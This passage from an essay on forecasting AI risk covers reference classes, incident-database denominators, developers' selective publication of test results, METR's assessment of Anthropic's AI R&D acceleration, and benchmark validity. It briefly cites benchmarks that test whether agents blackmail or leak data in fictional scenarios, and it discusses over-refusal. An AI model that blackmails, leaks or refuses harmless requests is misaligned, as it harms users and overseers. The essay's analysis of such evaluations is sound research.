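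They contrast the theory behind AI risk with the theory behind asteroid risk. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory connects today's AI systems to a future loss of control.

Their most original argument is about track records. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better on one common scoring rule, and a trillion on the Brier score. So a habit of exaggerating tiny risks could go unnoticed indefinitely.

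That goes too far, because it looks only at total scores, where ordinary events outweigh rare ones. Someone who examined only the 1 per cent forecasts would need far fewer. If a forecaster gives 1 per cent to 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen, and by the rule of three that is enough to reject a rate of 1 per cent. But no such check can establish whether being good at those 300 questions makes anyone good at forecasting extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem right on that point.

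Forecasts vary about as much as one would expect if people were relying on different intuitions. In a months-long tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on shorter-term questions, gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent. Participants had ample opportunity to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

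Defenders of these forecasts reply that everybody makes them anyway. An official who calls the risk "negligible" has made a forecast too vague for anyone to check. Putting forecasts in numbers can help people find mistakes they would otherwise miss. Suppose somebody puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a devastating AI cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. Those beliefs are inconsistent, because the cyberattack scenario alone contributes 1 per cent of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. The defenders add that nuclear escalation also lacks a good reference class, yet few people conclude that governments should stop estimating its risk.

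Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different uses. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on a number that nobody can justify to the people harmed by the restrictions, but not to forecasts used for research or private decisions. The lack of a base rate doesn't favour inaction either. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that this is hard to know if the forecasts are as unreliable as they say.

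### Averaging several classes

Most experienced forecasters consult several reference classes and combine them. Critics call the alternative "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its favourite class. Freitas-Groff replies that even then it is useful to see which classes someone has to accept to get a high or low estimate.

The table of extinction estimates shows how much the result depends on the choice of average. Suppose three reference classes give rates of 10, 1 and 0.001 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 3.7 per cent and the geometric mean is 0.2 per cent. If the lowest rate were one in a billion instead, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.01 per cent. A single estimate, if low enough, can therefore bring the geometric mean close to zero. Freitas-Groff's lowest figure for the share of resources is below one in ten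 billion, which largely explains the gap between the two means for that measure.

The arithmetic mean is the right one if the classes are rival answers to the question "what sort of case is this?" The forecaster gives each class a weight equal to the probability that it is the right guide, and the rules of probability then give

forecast = (weight 1 × rate 1) + (weight 2 × rate 2) + …

The geometric mean suits cases where several people estimate the same quantity and each is off by a random factor. Forecasters often use a version of it to pool their predictions. Reference classes usually look more like rival answers, so I expect the arithmetic mean to mislead less often.

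Weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent on rates of 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent give a forecast of 2.35 per cent, of which 2 percentage points come from the class with the highest rate. Arguing about whether the lowest rate is 0.1 or 0.01 per cent would be a waste of time. Moving 10 points of weight from the highest class to the lowest would cut the forecast to 1.36 per cent, so it is more useful to ask how closely the new case resembles the worst past ones.

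Reference classes that nearly duplicate each other should get less weight. Extinctions per species of great ape and extinctions per genus of great ape are two ways of grouping the same data, so including both at full weight would count humans' effect on other animals twice. Freitas-Groff reduces the weights of such classes for this reason.

*Multitudinous outside views* describes how its author beat other forecasters on share prices by reading the probabilities off the options market while they built models from historical prices. In hard cases, the author expects combining reference classes with an understanding of causes to work better than searching for the perfect class. Forecasters can sometimes do better by breaking the outcome into steps. For misuse of AI, they could separately estimate how often people attack a model and how often those attacks succeed. There is better data on each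 of these than on "AI catastrophes", though forecasters usually still have to guess how likely a successful attack is to lead to disaster.

### Incident counts and their missing denominators

For less extreme harms there are at least past cases to count. A count isn't a rate, though, and a base rate needs a denominator. The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

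Suppose a database records 100 incidents in one year and 200 in the next. Any of these invented stories would explain it:

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Harms | Share reported | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, more use | 400 million | 5 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, more danger | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
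| Second year, more reporting | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

In the first of the three explanations, incidents doubled while the risk per use halved. Someone forecasting next year's total harm should look at the 2,000 harms, while someone deciding whether to use the system should look at the rate of 5 per million uses. A forecaster can't tell from the count alone which explanation is correct.

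Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate the three factors for one kind of harm. They asked how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users bring the subject up. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. The team then built its own estimates from published figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and how often different versions of ChatGPT respond badly in difficult conversations of this kind. Combining these with estimates of the number of users gave the following:

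| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The database entries rose sixfold and the estimated harm rose by two-thirds, but the estimated risk per conversation nearly halved. A forecaster who used the number of entries to measure that risk would have wrongly concluded that it had risen.

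The last row is less independent than it looks. The team calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's failure rates, so dividing bad responses by conversations returns an average of those rates. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore OpenAI's finding about ChatGPT, which the team extended to every other chatbot. The estimates of millions of bad responses are also probably too high, because OpenAI measured the failure rates on deliberately challenging conversations. Mengesha and colleagues allow for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the numbers of conversations. With those margins, they find a 59 per cent probability that use rose while risk per use fell, a 10 per cent probability that both rose, and a 31 per cent probability of no clear verdict.

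Most kinds of deliberate attack, including cyberattacks and deepfake scams, could not be classified because attackers don't disclose how many attempts they make and nobody reports the failed ones.

### What the latest counts show

The AI Incident Database's latest full-year figure, published by Stanford HAI, is 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from the year before. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that sensitive chatbot conversations tripled over the same period. If all AI use grew as much, reported incidents per use fell by nearly half. That assumption is crude, because the database also covers driverless cars, facial recognition and much else, but the calculation shows how easily the count can rise while the rate falls.

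*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), published by the database itself, reports 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026, ending with number 1361. The roundup for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026) reports 148, numbered 1471 to 1618. The gap in numbering implies another 109 from February to April. The total for the nine months is 365, slightly more than the count for all of 2025.

Part of the rise from 108 to 148 reflects what the editors chose to work on, so it doesn't show that incidents are happening a third more often. Editors number entries when they add them, which may be long after the event. Atherton explains that some of the entries for May to July came from working through older reporting, and that the batch includes a concentrated set from Kosovo and a number of incidents with autonomous vehicles.

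Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that late additions also change the totals for past years. The most recent year has had the least time for additions, so comparing it with earlier years soon after it ends may well understate growth. A forecaster should note the date of each count and compare years only when each has had the same amount of time for additions.

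Choosing a different database changes the figures even more. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* puts the recent monthly average in the OECD's monitor at over 300, about ten times the AI Incident Database's pace in 2025. These differences matter a great deal to a forecast of how dangerous AI is, but not to a forecast of how many incidents a particular database will list next year, because that database's own past counts are then the right reference class.

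### Checking a database against mandatory records

Driverless cars are a rare case where press-based counts can be compared with better records. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these records to test how well the AI Incident Database reflects the real pattern of collisions.

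The team borrowed the idea of phases from epidemiology. Health officials often can't measure an outbreak precisely, but they can say whether it is emerging, spreading or settling down. The team defined six such phases for AI harms, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and wrote rules that assign each month to a phase based on the level and trend of the counts. They applied the rules separately to the database and to California's records over the same 85 months.

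The two sources put the same month in the same phase 15.3 per cent of the time. Chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa expresses such a result on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 of the 85 months in which the database had no driverless-car incidents. California's records never fell into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, so the two sources could not agree in those months. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance, which is a little better but still useless for most purposes. The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.12, or 0.20 after allowing for delays in press coverage.

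Adjusting for mileage also changed the apparent trend. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall, which would suggest that the cars were getting safer as companies drove them more. However, the decline could easily have been due to chance, so Abraham and colleagues have shown why the denominator matters, but not that the risk fell.

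They conclude that people who know the industry should judge the phase, with the statistics as one input. To show how, they read the incident reports, left out Teslas because a human was supervising, and looked for changes in which companies were driving where. They picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the arrival of Cruise's cars in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an incident in October 2023. Two of these roughly match shifts in California's collision records that the automated analysis had missed.

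This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that experts do better. The team did not convene a panel or give the human reading a score comparable with the kappa of 0.062. The people who did the reading had also analysed the collision records, so hindsight may have helped them. They also identified changes in how much companies were driving, not in how dangerous each mile was.

Most AI harms have no equivalent of California's mileage reports. For deepfakes, the team had to estimate use from how many people had bookmarked eight popular programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. From this estimate, it dated a lasting rise in deepfake incidents to March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The date held up when the team varied its statistical settings, but bookmarks measure interest in a tool rather than how many deepfakes people make with it. If each user started making ten times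 as many, the estimate of use wouldn't change, and the extra incidents would make each deepfake look more dangerous.

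## How much does the choice of what to publish weaken a good figure?

Incident counts depend on what journalists choose to cover, and the figures in system cards depend on what developers choose to publish. A forecaster who reads a good figure in a system card therefore learns both that the model achieved it and that the developer chose to publish it. A forecaster who ignores that choice can mistake nearly worthless evidence for strong evidence.

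### The requirement of total evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's requirement of total evidence, which he named in 1947, is that anyone who applies probability to a real question should use everything they know that bears on it. Someone who knows that a developer ran several tests but calculates as though it ran only one breaks this rule, even if the arithmetic is right.

Carnap's rule covers evidence a person already has. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking for more evidence can't make a decision worse on average, provided that looking is free. Let $U(a,s)$ be the value of taking action $a$ when the true state of the world is $s$, and let $e$ be the result of a test. The best a person can expect is

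deciding now: $\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$

looking first: $\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid e)\,U(a,s)$

The expected value of deciding after looking at a result can't be lower than that of deciding without looking, because a person who looks can ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway. It is higher if some possible result would make a different action better.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is high-risk. Releasing a high-risk model would cause a loss of 15 units, releasing a low-risk one would cause none, and delay causes a loss of 1 unit either way. Without more evidence, release has an expected loss of 1.5 units, so the regulator delays. The regulator then gets a test, at no added loss, that high-risk models pass half the time and low-risk models pass 90 per cent of the time. A pass, which has a probability of 86 per cent, lowers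 the chance of high risk to 5.8 per cent and the expected loss from release to 0.87. The regulator therefore releases after a pass and delays after a failure, which lowers the overall expected loss from 1 to 0.89.

Good's proof assumes that the person updates by Bayes' rule and expects to go on doing so. It also assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't change the world or the available options, which might not hold if attackers learned something from a test. The guarantee is an average over the possible results, so the regulator can still be unlucky and have a dangerous model pass. For readers of system cards, the most important assumption is that the person knows how probable each result was, which depends on how the result reached them.

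### One pass out of five

If the developer names one test in advance and the model passes it, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56. Suppose instead that the developer runs five independent tests of this kind and publishes one that the model passed. The evidence is then that the model passed at least one of the five. A high-risk model does so with probability $1 - 0.5^5$, or 96.9 per cent, and a low-risk model with probability $1 - 0.1^5$, or 99.999 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.97, so the published pass provides almost no evidence.

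| Tests run, one pass published | Likelihood ratio | Chance of high risk, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 9.7% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 10.0% |

A regulator who mistakes the best of five test results for the result of a single test does worse than one who ignores the test. Nearly every model passes at least one of the five tests, so the regulator releases nearly every model, with an expected loss of 1.46, compared with 1 for delay. Good's guarantee fails here because the regulator has updated on the wrong evidence.

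Running five tests doesn't by itself weaken the evidence. If the developer published all five results and every one was a pass, the likelihood ratio would be 0.053, and the chance of high risk would fall to 0.6 per cent. If the full results were one pass and four failures, the ratio would be about 347 and the chance would rise to 97 per cent. A reader who sees only one pass can't tell these cases apart. If the developer instead picked one of the five results at random to publish, a pass would keep its full likelihood ratio of 0.56, because the choice wouldn't depend on the results. Selection also matters less when the tests overlap. If the five were versions of the same test and always agreed, the developer would have only one chance of a pass.

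If a developer ran only one test, a published pass isn't weakened either by the fact that the developer would have hidden a failure. The developer would still have a pass to publish in 50 per cent of high-risk cases and 90 per cent of low-risk ones, so the ratio is still 0.56. A good figure is weaker evidence when the developer had several chances to obtain it. Choosing among judges, counting rules or model settings after seeing the results gives the developer those chances, even with a single test.

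Forecasters rarely know which procedure a developer followed. Suppose a forecaster thinks the developer was equally likely to have run one test or to have run five and published the best result, whatever the model's risk. The probability of seeing a published pass is then 0.734 for a high-risk model (the average of 0.5 and 0.969) and 0.95 for a low-risk one (the average of 0.9 and 0.99999). The ratio is 0.77, and the chance of high risk falls to 7.9 per cent.

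None of these calculations depends on the developer's motives. A team might drop four tests because the software broke, which is harmless if the software breaks as often on tests the model would have passed as on tests it would have failed. But engineers are more likely to look for a fault in the test after a surprising failure than after a pass. The published results would then favor passes even if everyone acted honestly.

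Critics also choose what to publish. Researchers who study attacks have reason to publish the ones that worked, so the academic literature probably overstates how easily models fail, while developers' documents probably understate it. Averaging the two wouldn't give a fair estimate, because nobody knows whether the biases are equal.

Selection also weakens a failure less than it weakens a pass. In the example, one failure on a test named in advance has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. If a critic runs five tests and publishes one failure, the ratio is 0.969 ÷ 0.410 = 2.4, because a low-risk model would pass all five 59 per cent of the time. That still raises the chance of high risk from 10 to 21 per cent.

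### When silence is bad news

If developers publish only good results, readers might try to learn from what is missing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that under certain conditions this inference forces everyone to disclose. Suppose a model's failure rate is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10 per cent, and each developer knows its own rate and can prove it. If readers assume that a silent developer has the average rate of 5.5 per cent, every developer with a rate of 5 or less will publish. Silence then implies a rate from 6 to 10, which averages 8, so developers with rates of 6 and 7 publish too. The average among those still silent rises to 9, then to 9.5, until only a developer with a rate of 10 per cent has nothing to gain by publishing. Under these assumptions, readers should therefore take silence to mean a rate of 10 per cent.

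The argument requires that developers can't lie about the result, that publishing is free, and that readers know the result exists. The last condition often fails, and Ronald Dye worked out the consequences in 1985. A developer with a bad result can then hide among those who never ran the test. This table shows what silence should do to the forecast if developers publish passes and keep quiet about failures:

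| Chance that the developer ran the test | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance of high risk, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 36% |
| 90% | 2.9 | 24% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 13% |
| 20% | 1.1 | 11% |

Publishing can also do harm, a case Robert Verrecchia analysed in 1983. Results might show attackers where a model is weak or show competitors how it was trained. If everyone knows that the developer ran the test, but security concerns block publication of half the passes, the ratio for silence is again 1.4. It would be higher if security concerns arose more often with risky models. For example, a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is likely to produce more sensitive material when the model is more capable.

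Security is a better reason for withholding prompts and transcripts than for withholding counts. Attackers would learn very little from knowing that a developer ran 12 tests and the model passed nine. But there may be no convention of publishing these counts, and forecasters can't infer much about a company's results when it omits counts nobody asked for.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) offers a rare measurement of whether what developers leave out is bad news. It examines safety frameworks, in which developers promise to test their models and act on the results, and compares successive versions with the developers' own accounts of what had changed. Those accounts missed 64 per cent of material changes on a strict standard and 30 per cent on a lenient one, which counted a change as identified if the account mentioned the general kind of commitment affected.

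Developers did not announce 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Learning that a change was unannounced therefore multiplies the odds that it weakened a commitment rather than strengthened one by 70 ÷ 52, or about 1.35. This makes silence evidence of a weakening, but far from conclusive evidence. Zhu points out that ordinary oversight could explain why some changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings go unmentioned more often. The figures concern promises rather than test results, and AI systems coded the changes, with one person reviewing part of the coding. The figures also leave out revisions for which the developer published a full marked-up comparison, as Anthropic has done for its main policy since version 2.2.

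### What developers' documents leave out

The missing details are often basic. Kaur's preliminary review of nine developers' documents found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents, including the one with that rate, showed how far the prompts tended to fail together. Without that information, a reader can't work out how many independent trials a figure is based on.

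Academic papers aren't reliably better. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap*. They cite an earlier survey of 445 articles on benchmarks, in which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also found no single safety protocol that testers had applied consistently to the leading models. Their rule was not to treat a high attack success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the judge was unclear. Forecasters could sensibly apply the same rule to low rates.

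Reporting standards would help with part of the problem. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, require each paper to include an inventory of its safety claims, with the scope of each claim and the material needed to check it. They designed the inventory to fit STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting AI evaluations transparently. Authors would publish their material where that was safe and show it to confidential reviewers where it wasn't. If confidential review was also impossible, they could still describe the result, but they couldn't use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release.

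The last rule is useful for forecasters too, because it limits how much weight they give a claim that can't be checked. They can follow it without accusing anyone of hiding bad results or denying that some material is too dangerous to share.

Even a complete account of one test doesn't reveal how many others were run, so Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, sampling plans and decision criteria before they decide on release. If a developer then runs five tests and would otherwise publish only the best, registration leads it to publish all five, or at least shows readers that four are missing. For example, because OpenAI's researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, readers could also see the disappointing finding that their simulation did not clearly beat the previous model's rate.

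Volunteering bad news can serve a similar purpose. In the example with even odds on whether the developer had picked the best of five, a published failure on another test would rule out a policy of showing only passes, so the published pass would regain its full weight. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reasoned in roughly this way about a document that Anthropic issued in August 2026. Some of the disclosures were alarming, but he was moderately reassured because the company hadn't been obliged to make them. His reassurance depended on the company "not silently omitting the worst of it". That condition is necessary because a developer could admit to minor failures and still withhold a serious one.

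### What METR saw at Anthropic

That August report is also one of the few cases in which outsiders have compared a developer's public account with its internal data. It covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

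The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's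 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it would have been equally consistent with an estimate of 1.2. A reader who considered every value between 1 and 2 equally likely would have guessed 1.5. So the choice of words can hide as much as the choice of tests, even when there is only one result to describe. The wording may not have been meant to play down the number, since a report on whether a company has crossed a threshold will naturally describe its estimates as above or below that threshold.

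METR also ran a longer investigation, from August to October, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and staff. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the unreleased models raised an estimate based on a composite of benchmarks from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also thinks that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have read the data as a single jump, with no lasting change of pace.

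Anthropic had newer models by October, so disclosure explains only part of the gap between the August report and the October estimate. METR's review of the August report is the fairer comparison because it covers the same models, and the disagreement there is narrower.

### A verdict without its evidence

Selection is also a problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes METR's reasons for believing that AI caused most of the speed-up, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project or see the unredacted version.

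White (2026), Anthropic's UK head, wrote to a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, she accepted that the redactions make the work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, that commercial sensitivity may justify withholding the material from the public but not from a parliamentary committee that would receive it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

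Anthropic controlled which evidence was published, but METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted material. This makes METR's conclusions more useful to a forecaster than the evidence that remains. To weigh a conclusion, a forecaster can compare how often METR would reach it if it were true with how often METR would reach it if it were false. If METR would report a doubling in 80 per cent of cases where the pace had doubled and 20 per cent of cases where it hadn't, the likelihood ratio is 4, whatever the redacted pages contain. The forecaster has to guess those two percentages from METR's record and independence, and METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

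Anthropic's agreement adds less than it might seem to, because the company had reasons to lean either way. Fast progress is bad news for a safety threshold but good news for investors. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

METR has worked under stricter terms. Its October review of part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), states that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, and that it made no redactions. A veto over a single review wouldn't weaken a favourable verdict, just as a company's willingness to hide a failure doesn't weaken a pass on its only test, but a veto over several reviews would weaken it, because the company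 could publish whichever one it liked best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It adds that outsiders who rely on public information usually can't tell whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

Evaluators can reduce that uncertainty without revealing secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can therefore tell whether important evidence exists that they haven't seen. Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on that knowledge, which readers usually lack.

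## Can a mean benchmark score be turned into a probability of harm?

A developer could publish every result it has, and a mean benchmark score would still be a share of test tasks, whereas harm comes in deaths, dollars or stolen records. Suppose a model solves 55 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles. To estimate the damage, a forecaster also needs to know how many criminals would use the model, how often they would attack, how often they would succeed and what each success would cost:

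expected yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If we leave out the damage, we get the expected number of successful attacks. When that number is small and the attacks are independent, it is close to the probability of at least one successful attack. The benchmark score matters only through its effect on these quantities, and it may affect them very differently. For example, a model that writes better phishing emails could raise the chance that an attack succeeds without attracting new attackers.

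### Does the score measure what its name suggests?

A probability of harm calculated from a mean benchmark score is unreliable if the benchmark doesn't measure the ability it is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. A safety test that looks for the word "hibiscus" has no construct validity, because the presence of that word doesn't show whether a model is safe.

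For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but only about 41 per cent gave a widely accepted definition. Alignment benchmarks were especially likely to measure disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. About 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

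*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. A mean safety score therefore usually counts a rude reply and a dangerous one equally. Yu and colleagues also object to calling such proportions "probabilities" of unsafe behaviour, because benchmarks typically report them without confidence intervals or any allowance for conditions that differ from the test. They warn, too, that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

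### One ability or many?

Models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the others. Statisticians can test whether a single underlying quantity, called a general factor, could account for most of the differences between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90 per cent, but for only five benchmarks and 19 models. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge.

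A general factor may not be an ability. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so scores can rise together even if the abilities behind them are distinct, much as children's vocabulary and shoe size both increase with age. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025) found that the dominant factor in a large public set of results was mostly a stand-in for model size. The factor disappeared once the analysis treated size and ability separately, and the new analysis also predicted scores on unseen tests better. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adds that the number of factors researchers find depends as much on their rule for counting factors as on the data.

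Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the largest recent comparison. Model rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as with rankings on other reasoning tests. A specialised capability score may therefore add little to what a forecaster already knows about a model's general ability. But the models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and the tests might distinguish between abilities better among leading models of similar size.

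### Safety scores that track capability

If safety scores also rise with general capability, a developer can make a model more capable and present the result as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in their 2024 paper of the same name. They calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models and correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, both of which developers had used as evidence of alignment. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people like a model's answers, so a link with capability is unsurprising, but Ren and colleagues also found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks.

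Results from later studies are more mixed. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same label. For example, models' rankings by accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a forecaster who sees it rise may be seeing better reasoning rather than less bias.

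Models that score well at refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on tests of over-refusal, which check whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks and found that three abilities fitted the data better than one. A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance, while three explained 77 per cent. Averaging refusal and over-refusal tests can produce a meaningless score. For example, a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing would both average 50 per cent over one test of each kind.

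Safetywashing doesn't explain all the results on benchmarks for AI agents either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models on four such benchmarks and on several outside measures. Scores on two tests of knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. In a larger set of about 40 models, the last two figures became −0.16 and 0.34, and the data can't establish whether either change is real. A small sample had already misled the team once, when a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks over seven models suggested a trade-off that disappeared with 18 models.

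The same study shows how a model can look safe because it is incompetent. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so some of that score may have come from the small model's inability to finish the tasks. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, Llama correctly cleared only 4 per cent of the harmless records. Forecasters should be reluctant to extend a safety trend to more capable models if the weaker ones were safe only because they failed to complete the tasks.

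### Asking experts to supply the missing link

Even a valid test of hacking ability doesn't measure how much that ability helps a criminal, so some researchers ask experts to estimate it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) is a pilot study that uses Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking contests. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough ranking by difficulty.

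In the scenario, a criminal group emails staff at a large company, installs malware and then steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated the chance of success for only one step, developing and deploying the malware. They assumed that the emails had worked and that the group had full access to the AI model. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25 per cent without AI. The team showed the experts five puzzles, which had taken the fastest humans from seven minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each puzzle, the team asked what the chance would be if that were the hardest one the model could solve.

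The team invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven completed the two-hour workshop, but it excluded two of those seven for misunderstanding the question. For each puzzle, the experts made an estimate alone, discussed it in one of two groups and then revised it. The team concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent.

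The experts behind that range split into two groups. On the hardest puzzle, one group gave final estimates of 70, 70 and 75 per cent, and the other gave 38 and 38 per cent. The mean is 58 per cent, more than ten points from any expert's estimate. The first group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. The second group thought contest puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malware, which involves many connected problems at once.

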